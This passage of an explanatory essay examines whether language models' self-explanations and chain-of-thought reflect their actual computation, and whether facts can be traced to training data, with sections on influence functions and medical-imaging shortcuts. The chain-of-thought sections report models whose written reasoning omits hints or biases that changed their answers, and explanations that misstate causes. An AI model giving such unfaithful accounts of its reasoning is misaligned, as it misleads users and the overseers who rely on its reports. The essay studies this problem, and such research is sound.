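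Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learns to add and learns to explain addition in different ways. It learns to explain by imitating its training text, where people describe carrying the 1. It learns to add through changes to its weights that improve its answers, and the resulting method need not resemble the explanation.

This is one example from a model released in 2024, so we can't infer from it how often such accounts are false. The tracing method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and it may have missed other parts of the computation. But the example shows that a model can give a correct answer with a correct justification and still misdescribe how it got there.

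### Written reasoning that omits a cause

Claude explained the sum after it had answered. Many current models write out their reasoning first, so the reasoning can affect the answer. *Faithfulness* is how closely a stated explanation matches the computation that produced the answer. Researchers usually test it by introducing something that influences the answer and checking whether it appears in the written reasoning.

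In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues biased models towards wrong answers, for instance by suggesting an answer in the prompt. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, but the models' written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the bias. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave newer reasoning models hints to the answers. When a model used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek's R1.

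According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), people came to trust models' written reasoning because it improves answers and looks like real reasoning. But it can do both without being a true report of how the model reached its answer, and training that rewards right answers doesn't check whether the model followed the reasoning it wrote.

However, an explanation can omit a cause without giving a false one. A student who solves a problem after glancing at a neighbour's answer may really have worked through the steps on her page, even if she wouldn't have chosen them without the glance. Researchers still disagree about how to count such cases. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites an argument from one paper that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer, and a finding from another that measured faithfulness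 depends on the classifier used to detect it.

A model may also give different answers to the same prompt, so if its answer changes after someone adds a hint, the hint may not be the reason. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore recommends that tests account for this variation instead of treating a single run as definitive. *What Would Falsify It?* explains that even repeated runs can't show why an explanation leaves out a hint that changed the answer. The computation behind the explanation may not have used the hint, or it may have used the hint without naming it. The text looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which happened.

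The most favourable recent evidence comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which tested whether a model's explanations help others predict its behaviour. One model answered a question and explained its choice. Other models tried to predict its answer to a slightly altered question, with and without the explanation. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. Very weak models gave less faithful explanations, but above a modest level of ability, larger models' explanations weren't consistently more faithful.

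The same paper reports a troubling exception. One question was whether a car should swerve to avoid pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, a model chose to swerve, contrary to what its explanation had implied. Claude Opus 4.5's explanation for the same question was similarly misleading.

An explanation that improves predictions must contain some information about how the model behaves, but it can still be wrong about the cause. Claude's account of carrying the 1 would help someone predict that it will answer 85 when asked for 47 plus 38, because the school method and Claude's method give the same result. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) makes this point about models that explain human choices, arguing that a system can predict a choice and give a plausible reason for it without identifying why the person made it.

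Models also make simpler claims about themselves, such as "I'm uncertain". *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) tests these claims by changing how a situation is described to the model while keeping the model's working state the same. As the title indicates, the model's reports change with the wording. A reliabilist who wants to use a model's expressions of doubt as evidence would need to check that they depend on the doubt and not on how the situation is worded.

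### What a model can report about its internal states

Some of a model's reports about itself do depend on its internal states. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns in Claude, each linked to a word. The researchers asked Claude to choose a sport silently and then name it. Just before it answered, the pattern for "soccer" was strong. When they replaced it with an equally strong pattern for "rugby", Claude reported that it had been thinking of rugby.

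To find the patterns, they used a method called the *Jacobian lens*. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full paper, defines it with an average over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final) ÷ ∂h(layer)

Here h(layer) is a hidden state partway through the model, and h(final) is the hidden state at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. J measures how a small change in h(layer) usually affects h(final). The model already turns final hidden states into scores for words, so applying J to h(layer) and then scoring the result gives the words that h(layer) makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

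This definition makes the soccer experiment less impressive than it sounds. The method looks for patterns that make the model likely to say a particular word, so we would expect adding the "rugby" pattern to make it say "rugby". The same applies to an experiment in which the researchers told Claude that they might have inserted a thought and added the pattern for "lightning". Claude identified the thought as lightning, but it might have given the same reply if the pattern had only made it more likely to say the word.

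Other experiments are harder to explain in this way. When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" appears before it answers "8". When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6". They also replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in questions about a country's capital, language, continent and currency, and all four answers changed to the correct ones for China. A pattern that only made Claude more likely to say "China" wouldn't have produced "Beijing" and "yuan".

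These results suggest that Claude can report some of the intermediate steps it uses, at least when a step corresponds to a single word. But most of its processing doesn't go through these patterns, which make up less than a tenth of its internal activity. When the researchers removed the strongest ones, Claude still wrote fluently and extracted facts from passages about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Anthropic says that recalling simple facts also mostly happens without these patterns.

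So Claude may be unable to report the step from "France" to "Paris", even though it can report that it has France in mind. People usually can't describe how they recall a capital either. The honest reply to "how did you get that?" might then be "I just recalled it".

Outside experts were interested but cautious. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who developed an influential theory of human conscious access, discuss the parallels with such access, the limits of those parallels, and further tests. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the method has found something significant, but warns that it is easy to read too much into explanations devised after seeing the results.

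What Claude can report using the patterns matters more here than whether they amount to a human-like workspace. In the soccer experiment, Claude reported what it had chosen, but not why it had chosen soccer over tennis. A model could be very good at reporting its choices and still be bad at reporting the reasons for them.

### Can training make self-explanations more truthful?

If models learn to explain themselves by imitating people, developers could instead train them on true descriptions of their own computations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains five models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to describe features inside Llama and predict what happens when researchers change its internal states or remove parts of its input. The trained models can describe features that weren't in their training examples. Llama describes itself better than the other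 models do, which the paper attributes to privileged access to its own states.

Other work also finds that models have an advantage in describing themselves. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reviews experiments in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could, and sometimes described rules they had learned only from examples. It also reports that training a model to explain itself takes considerably less data than training it to explain a different model. But in one study of judgments about language, most of the apparent advantage came from similarity between models. A model can predict a similar model well by considering what it would do itself, without special access to the other model.

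*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises a different objection, that a model's computations already use its own internal representations, while another model has to learn to translate them. The advantage therefore follows from how models are built and doesn't show that they introspect in the psychological sense. This seems right about the word "introspect", but it wouldn't make the reports less true. People presumably also have better access to their own headaches because of how their nervous systems are connected. A user who wants to know where an answer came from only needs the report to depend on the right state and usually be correct.

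*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) trains models to disclose what influenced their answers, without requiring researchers to understand the internal computation. The method adds one factor Δ, such as a phrase, to a prompt X to make a second prompt X′. If the answer changes, the method attributes the change to Δ, the only difference between the prompts, and a faithful explanation should mention Δ.

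A model might learn to mention anything in a prompt that looks like a planted influence. It would then pass the test even if its reports didn't depend on what had affected its answer. Researchers could check for this by also adding phrases that don't change the answer. A truthful model should list the phrases that changed its answer as influences and leave out the others.

### People misreport causes too

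*Telling more than we can know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

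In later experiments on *choice blindness*, researchers showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and secretly handed them the one they hadn't chosen. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares models' explanations with this kind of confabulation, in which people sincerely give false accounts of their behaviour.

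Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such cases infer a likely cause of their choice from general ideas about why people choose things, much as an onlooker would, rather than observing the cause itself. Lindsey and colleagues give a similar explanation of why Claude describes carrying the 1. Both the people and Claude base their accounts on what usually explains that kind of behaviour, so the accounts are true only when the usual explanation happens to apply.

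It would therefore be unfair to say a model doesn't know a fact merely because it misdescribes how it reached the answer. A person might work out 36 plus 59 by adding 60 and 35, describe the school method out of habit, and still know that the answer is 95. People would know very little if knowledge required them to describe accurately how they reached each belief.

The comparison doesn't justify trusting models' reports as much as people's. Psychologists have spent decades working out when people's accounts of their own thinking are usable. We also know from plenty of experience that someone who has just looked up a capital in an atlas can normally tell us so. The source reports that Afendulev and colleagues studied are the closest equivalent in models, but nobody has established how accurate they are in ordinary use.

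We can test reports from both people and models by changing the suspected cause and seeing whether they change with it. The shoppers failed this test because moving a pair of stockings affected their choices but not their explanations. The models' source reports passed a version of it in a very simple setting. Claude's account of how it adds would presumably fail, since it doesn't match the method researchers found.

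A false account of the cause matters more if knowledge requires a belief to be based on good reasons. The doctor who chose a drug because of a holiday didn't know at the time that it worked, even if it did. If he later reads the trials, he may come to believe it because of them, and would then give up the belief if they turned out to be fraudulent. A model can do something similar within a conversation, where its later answers may depend on reasons it has already written down. But its weights don't change, so in a new conversation it will answer from whatever it relied on before.

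## Can outsiders trace a fact to where the model learned it?

If a model can't name the text it learned a fact from, someone with a copy of the training data can look for that text. They could search for documents that state the fact or for documents that changed the model's answer, but these two searches often find different documents.

### Searching for the same words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for highlighting phrases in a response from the Allen Institute's OLMo models that also occur word for word in the training data. For one of these models, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens, in about four and a half seconds.

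The search is fast because the index is sorted. The index stores only the position of each token in the training data, ordered alphabetically by the text from that token onward. To look up a phrase, the program finds where the phrase would fall in that order, as a reader does with a dictionary. The training text that shares the longest opening with the phrase is always right next to that place. OLMoTrace repeats this from every token of the response, keeps the longest and most unusual matches, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by the words they share with the conversation.

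In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool found that phrase in the training data. A user can then often open the original web page and decide whether to trust it. But Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the response, or even that it supports the claim, since the writer might have repeated the phrase only to deny it.

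The tool also misses documents that say the same thing in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens but poorly on those longer than 15, because every new name interrupts the match. Facts are even easier to reword than code. An article about the French president's office in Paris could help teach a model which city is the capital without containing any phrase the model later produces.

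### Estimating what a document changed

*Training-data attribution* means estimating which training documents caused an output. A researcher could remove one document, train the model again and see whether the answer changes, but testing every document this way would take billions of training runs. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes retraining on random subsets of the data instead, which takes less computation but still too much for a large model.

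*Influence functions* estimate the effect of removing a document from a single trained model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula, which in slightly different notation is

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training document and q is a question with an answer. L is the *loss*, which is high when the model gives a text low probability. ∇L(z) lists, for each weight, how the loss on z would change if that weight increased slightly, and ∇L(q) does the same for q. H is the curvature of the average loss over the training data, and it accounts for some weights being easier to shift than others. A positive score means that removing z would make the answer less likely.

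Suppose a toy model has one weight, w, and gives "Paris" the probability p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ʷ). Its training data are ten sentences about the capital of France, eight naming Paris and two naming Lyon, so after training p is 0.8. The loss is −ln p for a sentence naming Paris and −ln(1 − p) for one naming Lyon. From these we get:

- the slope of the loss for a Paris sentence, p − 1 = −0.2
- the slope of the loss for a Lyon sentence, p = 0.8
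- the curvature, H = p(1 − p) = 0.16

The influence of one Paris sentence on the answer "Paris" is (−0.2 × −0.2) ÷ 0.16 = 0.25, and that of one Lyon sentence is (−0.2 × 0.8) ÷ 0.16 = −1. Dividing by the ten sentences gives the estimated change in loss if we remove one of them. The toy model is simple enough to check this by retraining:

| Sentence removed | Estimated change in loss | Actual change | New probability of "Paris" |
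|---|---|---|---|
| One naming Paris | +0.025 | +0.028 | 77.8% |
| One naming Lyon | −0.100 | −0.105 | 88.9% |

The estimates are good. They also show that a true sentence can affect the model less than a false one, because the model already predicts "Paris" and learns little from another sentence that names it. With eight million sentences naming Paris and two million naming Lyon, removing any single sentence would change practically nothing, even though the model answers "Paris" only because of the combined effect of the Paris sentences.

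In a real model, ∇L(z) has billions of entries and H has billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to compress ∇L(z) and approximate H. Sindlinger and colleagues list three further problems. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens in large models. The true effect of removing a document also varies from one retraining to the next, and testing documents one at a time can miss the combined effect of a group.

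Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, still call finding the most influential data a fundamental open problem. To trace a model's output to its training data, they train the model slightly towards and away from that output and check which training documents it then predicts better or worse.

### Stating a fact and influencing the answer

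*TRAK* (2023) defines *fact tracing* as identifying the training examples that cause a model to produce a given fact. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues tried this with a model of 8 billion weights and all 365 million web passages in its training data. They used about 5,400 facts, for example that Carleton College is in the USA.

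They compared their own influence method, TrackStar, with two ordinary search methods that don't use the model. For each method, they checked how often at least one of the top ten passages stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average rise in probability |
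|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Search by similar meaning | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages had about two and a half times as much effect on the answer. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for those TrackStar chose.

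This partly reflects how the test works. TrackStar picks passages that should make the finished model more likely to give the answer, and the extra training step measures almost the same thing. The test also comes after the model has finished learning, so a passage that taught it a fact early in training may have little effect if the model is trained on it again at the end. The Paris sentences in the toy model were an example of this. Chang and colleagues suggest that this may be why TrackStar found fewer passages stating the most common facts. They also found that influential passages were more likely to state the fact as models got larger and trained for longer.

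Sindlinger and colleagues avoided the timing problem by removing text before training. They trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on a version without the sentences that named both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences naming only one part if that name was fairly rare. On 3,221 facts that Wikipedia seemed to cover well, accuracy fell only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5 percent.

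By these figures, the first model had learned about 660 of the facts. The second failed on 261 of those, but the overall drop was small because it got some others right that the first had missed. So the second model still got roughly three-fifths of the learned facts right after the sentences most likely to state them were removed.

The model may still have read those facts rather than inferred them. A page can name Warsaw in one sentence and call it Poland's capital in the next, without repeating the name. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) also finds that deleting sentences that name both things doesn't guarantee a fact is absent from the data.

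The 261 lost facts are a better test of influence functions, because the model needed the removed text to learn them. Among the ten sentences that an influence function ranked highest for each fact, 19 percent named both parts of the fact and 66 percent named only one. A sentence that names one part could still have helped, for instance by making the right answer more familiar. But 22 percent of the top sentences had no verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to a step in the method that gives extra weight to names in very short texts. Some of the mismatch between the sentences that state a fact and those ranked as most influential may therefore come from the method rather than from how the model learned.

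### Which of them is the basis?

On the causal account of the basing relation, a document can be the basis for a model's belief only if it is evidence for the fact and also influenced the model's answer. A document that states the fact on good authority is evidence even if the model never used it, and the model may have learned its answer from a document that is no evidence at all.

An example from Chang and colleagues shows what can go wrong when a document does only one of these. Their model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the passage that TrackStar ranked highest was about a different Alemayehu, a political scientist in California. If passages like that produced the answer, the model was guessing from an Ethiopian name, much as it might guess that someone called Lindgren was born in Sweden. A keyword search might still find a page that states where Shumye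 died. A user who saw that page would then have excellent evidence that the answer was correct, but would misunderstand why the model gave it.

However, a document can help give a model a reason to believe a claim without stating that claim. For the claim that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the passage TrackStar ranked highest was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. That passage alone is no evidence about Munich, but many like it could teach a model that orchestras usually come from the city they are named after. Combined with the fact that Munich is in Germany, that pattern is quite a good reason to believe the claim.

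In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that surrounding explanations matter. They took 36 research papers, legal opinions and medical case reports that their models had not been trained on, and used other models to rewrite each as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. They then trained models on equal amounts of text that either mostly repeated the originals or included the rewrites. In one test, a 7-billion-weight model scored 37.2 percent on multiple-choice questions about stated facts after training on only the originals, and 42.3 percent after training on only the rewrites, even though the rewrites contained the exact tested phrases less often.

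The model trained only on rewritten versions was less likely to produce the original wording, so repetition still helps a model reproduce text. But the text that helps a model recognise a fact may be spread over several explanations of the subject. A search for the sentence that states the fact would then find only part of what the model learned it from.

### Facts that no document states

A model can also learn a fact that no sentence in its training data states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) gave five well-known cities codenames, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 further on about 5,000 statements per codename, each giving the city's distance or compass direction from another place. In one statement, City 50337 was about 11,800 kilometres from Santiago. Each distance fits a circle of possible places, so no single statement identifies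 the city, but a few hundred together do. The researchers also added random errors of up to 200 kilometres to the distances and left out known cities within 2,000 kilometres of the coded city.

They then asked the model which city each codename stood for, without letting it write out any reasoning. Across ten training runs, it named the right city 56 percent of the time on average. When given a list of five local foods, four of them from nearby countries, it gave the right one a probability of 57 percent. When they put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt instead of training the model on them, it did no better than their baselines. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 after the same training.

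The model was told in its instructions that the codes stood for real cities, which helped. It also favoured famous places. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to answer "Istanbul", even after training on distances to other Turkish cities, and it had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. This bias weakens a reliabilist's case that the model knew City 50337 was Paris. If it would also have answered "Paris" for a small town nearby, its answer shows that it had found roughly the right region and picked the most famous city there.

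An influence function wouldn't find a single source for this answer, because the evidence is spread across thousands of statements and removing any one would make almost no difference. Unlike a person who has forgotten where she read something, the model can still produce evidence of this kind, since it could estimate distances to faraway cities it hadn't trained on with an average error of 283 kilometres. But it might have identified the city as Paris first and worked out those distances from that. Nobody tested whether it would give the distances as its reason, or change its answer if someone corrected them.

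Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the task on Google's Gemma 3 12B. When they trained small additions to the MLPs in every layer, the model almost never identified the city. Training an addition to just one middle layer partly worked, at least for Tokyo. So did adding a single learned list of numbers whenever the codename appeared. They suggest that training steers the codename towards a representation of the city that the model already has. On that account, training adjusts one list of numbers until the model gives the right distances, and the model can then draw on what it already knows about Tokyo. It doesn't have to work out the city's position from the distances. The lists differed a lot between training runs, so it is not clear exactly what they represent.

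More recent work explains why some facts support this kind of inference better than others. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, taught models arbitrary labels that followed a hidden rule. In a made-up novel, for example, every European place might have a crab as its emblem and every Asian place a zebra. After learning that Paris has a crab, a model could give Munich the right emblem only by using what it already knew about continents. Across eleven models and 70 such rules, success depended more on how easily a simple probe could read the original facts from the model before the new training (within-model correlations were 0.87 to 0.92). Being able to recall those facts wasn't enough. So even a complete list of the sentences about crabs wouldn't explain the answer about Munich, which also depends on how the model stored what it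 learned much earlier.

A model that combines scattered facts can reach a false conclusion. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that the same mechanism produces sound inferences when the things it associates are causally related and false ones when they aren't. An outsider could more easily tell which has happened if the model wrote down its steps, because each step might be a fact that some document states. Models are also much better at combining separately learned facts when they can reason in writing before answering, according to *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026).

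### Training models to cite their sources

Developers could also make tracing easier by teaching a model where its facts come from. Without such training, models were very bad at citing sources from memory. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mentions studies from 2023 and 2024 in which 86 to 91 percent of the references models gave were invented. Of the real references, 24 to 46 percent contained errors.

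In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues trained a small model on 100,000 short documents about invented people. They gave each document a code and inserted it after every sentence. They then used half of the documents to teach the model to answer questions with a citation, and tested it on the other half. It answered 88.8 percent of the questions correctly, and its first-choice citation was the right document for 47.3 percent of those correct answers. The model therefore gave both the right answer and the right source for about 42 percent of the questions.

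The codes contained parts of people's surnames, which might have given the model a hint. When the codes were random numbers instead, 95.9 percent of the model's answers were right, but only 39.8 percent of its citations for those answers were correct. That is still far better than chance, since there were tens of thousands of documents to choose from. Putting the code only at the end of each document didn't work unless the model also learned to write out the rest of the document before citing it.

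In this experiment each fact appeared in exactly one document, so there was only one right citation. Huang and colleagues tried the harder task of training a model to cite Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and ordinary web pages by title. When they added the title to the end of each document, the model learned to cite mainly when it repeated the text closely. Training it on extra questions and answers that went in both directions, from a title to its facts and from a fact to its title, raised the share of correct citations by up to 30.2 percentage points.

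For long answers, Huang and colleagues counted a citation as correct if the cited document supported the claim. Such a citation helps readers check the claim, but the model may have learned the same fact earlier, in its original training. Even in the experiment with invented people, a correct citation doesn't prove that the model used its memory of the document to answer. The model learned that a woman called Lora Johnston works at Microsoft and which code goes with that statement, so it could give the code the way someone recites a memorised bibliography. To find out, we would need to edit what the model had learned from the document and see whether its answer and its citation changed together.

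### What a successful trace would establish

Suppose someone traces an answer to a page in a good encyclopedia. They can establish that the fact had a sound source by reading the page and checking how its author learned it. A keyword search is enough to find the page, but this check would work just as well if the model had never seen it.

To show that the model relied on a particular page, outsiders would have to retrain it without that page, or estimate the page's influence with a method they had checked against retraining. A successful trace would matter to a reliabilist, because a model's reliability depends partly on its training data. It would also suit those who think that models only pass on what others know, because it would lead to the person who knew the fact first.

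Neither result would show that the model could judge the source, as Goldman's Sally judged her newspaper. Researchers could test that by training two copies of a model on the same invented claim, attributed to a reference work for one copy and to a notorious hoax site for the other. These sources would be more realistic than the tagged definitions Krasheninnikov and colleagues used. If both copies became equally sure of the claim, the one given the reference work would have learned from a good source without taking its quality into account. An internalist would also want the model to be able to use its judgment of the source later, when someone challenges the answer.

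A clear trace isn't always a good sign, either. If the model's answer depended on one page, an error on that page would have made the answer wrong. A model may have the best grounds for facts that can't be traced to any particular source, such as the capital of France.

### Why outsiders can't trace the leading models

OLMoTrace works because the Allen Institute makes OLMo's training data available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the full training data of their leading models, so outsiders can't search it. Influence functions need the model's weights as well as the data. If a developer releases only the weights, researchers can compute the gradient of the loss for any document, but they don't have a list of the documents the model was trained on.

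Huang and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. A summary might show that a model was trained on Wikipedia, but nobody can use it to find the sentence that states a particular fact, or to retrain the model without that sentence. A web search can find a page that states the fact, but it can't show that the page was in the training data.

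Developers could run these methods on their own models and publish the results, but outsiders would have to trust their account of the training data. Outsiders also cannot safely assume that a leading model learns facts in the same way as the models they can study. Chang and colleagues found that in larger models, the text that most influenced an answer was more likely to be text that supported it, but their largest model had 8 billion weights and trained on 160 billion different tokens, about a thirtieth as many as OLMo's training data contain.

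## When success that nobody can explain should count

If nobody can find the basis for a model's answers, we may have to judge it only by how often it has been right. Some of the clearest examples come from medical imaging, where researchers have trained neural networks to predict things that doctors couldn't see in the images. These networks output only a score for each possible answer, so they can't give any explanation, even a false one.

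### Sex from a photograph of the eye

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks to predict risk factors for heart disease, including sex, from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. The training photographs came from 284,335 patients. On photographs of new patients, the networks predicted sex with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.97, which means they ranked a random pair of one man and one woman correctly about 97% of the time. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

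The score was the same for 12,026 participants in a British health study, most of them white, and 999 patients of an American eye-screening service, most of them Hispanic and diabetic. The networks' estimates of age were also off by a little over three years on average, compared with seven or eight for always guessing the average age.

Poplin and colleagues tried to find out what revealed a patient's sex by mapping the areas that seemed to matter for each prediction. Ophthalmologists then looked for patterns in the maps for 100 photographs, without knowing which prediction each map was for. The maps for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Those for age, smoking and blood pressure highlighted blood vessels.

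The maps give only a clue to the basis, because they can show that the optic disc matters but not whether its size, colour or some other feature does. The maps also came from smaller, weaker networks that the researchers trained separately, so they may not describe the networks that scored 0.97. But even without an explanation, the score shows that retinal photographs contain information about sex, because a network that had found none would have scored about 0.5 on new patients.

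### Recorded race from an X-ray

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict from chest X-rays whether patients identified as Asian, Black or White. Radiologists generally thought this was almost impossible. The networks achieved AUCs between 0.91 and 0.98 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training images.

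Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social category, not a biological one, so they needed to explain how it could show up in an X-ray at all. They tested several possible explanations by checking how well other information predicted race:

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
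| X-ray with the brightest areas, such as bone, dimmed | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| Unaltered X-ray | 0.97 to 0.99 |

None of the obvious candidate features was nearly as predictive as the X-ray itself. The networks still did well on images filtered so heavily that radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays. Blanking out any one-ninth of the image barely affected performance, and in most cases a single ninth was nearly as useful as the whole. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that they could not isolate the features responsible for the networks' success.

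Later research has found part of the answer. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether the information lies in the shades of grey rather than the body's structure. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that Burns and colleagues showed a model can predict race from just a count of how many pixels have each brightness. This count leaves out where the pixels are, so it can't contain the shape of a rib or a lung. Sutariya and Petersen also cite evidence that technical settings, such as the direction from which the X-ray was taken, contribute a lot.

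*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a similar pattern for heart ultrasound. Predictions of age and sex carried over to other institutions, but predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well. The race predictions seemed to depend on confounders, other characteristics that happened to be more common in one group of patients than another.

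In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to describe differences between X-rays that a classifier confidently labelled White and those it confidently labelled Asian. Many of the differences concerned medical procedures, such as the position of an implanted tube's tip. This fits the idea that networks detect differences in how hospitals treat and photograph patients. However, the classifier may not have relied on the differences the system described. On a separate set of 57 comparisons with known answers, the system's first description scored only 47 percent.

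So the basis probably includes differences in how hospitals take and process X-rays, but this explanation is incomplete. Gichoya and colleagues' networks also worked when all the training images came from one hospital location or one type of equipment, which should have removed some of those differences.

Doctors also need to know whether networks that diagnose disease *use* information about race. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the same study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) predicted whether patients were Black from the hidden states of a network trained only to detect disease, with an AUC of 0.86. But as with probes of language models, the information can be present without affecting the output.

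In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the information a linear probe could read about a patient characteristic and measured how much worse the diagnoses became. The probes could read race with an AUC of 0.83, but removing that information lowered the diagnostic AUC by only 0.0015. Removing information about heart failure, which was harder to read (AUC 0.77), lowered it by 0.018, about twelve times as much.

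This doesn't show that diagnostic networks ignore race. A more flexible probe could still recover race after the removal, and diagnoses remained more accurate for some racial groups than others. Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes MIT research in which models seemed to use race, gender and age as shortcuts in diagnosis.

### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

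A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the right answer in the data at hand but is unrelated to what makes the answer right. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a clear example in a study of 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a group of hospitals in Indiana.

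A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Another sign that something was wrong was that the network did much better on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays than on either set alone, where it scored 0.805 and 0.733 respectively.

Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia for 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays and only 1.2 percent of those from the NIH. A network that recognised the hospital could therefore do well without detecting any sign of disease. Suppose we pick one X-ray with pneumonia and one without from the combined collection. The first comes from Mount Sinai with probability 0.915, and the second comes from the NIH with probability 0.80. A rule that always ranks Mount Sinai above the NIH gets such a pair right and has to guess when both come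 from the same hospital. Its AUC is

0.915 × 0.80 + ½ × (0.915 × 0.20 + 0.085 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues found that this rule scored 0.861 on their test set. They also trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for over 99.9 percent of X-rays from both hospitals. One cue was a metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the picture, but most parts of the image were enough by themselves to identify the hospital.

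A network that *can* recognise the hospital need not use this when it looks for pneumonia. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Five percent of each set had pneumonia, but the split between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at those two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
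| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When knowing the hospital did not help predict the disease, the network did about equally well everywhere. As the hospital became more predictive, the network scored better at the hospitals it was trained on and tended to score worse in Indiana.

The shortcut made the original network look better than it was, but the network had still learned something about pneumonia. It scored 0.815 in Indiana, while networks trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai alone or the NIH alone scored 0.756 and 0.725 there. These scores are uncertain because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

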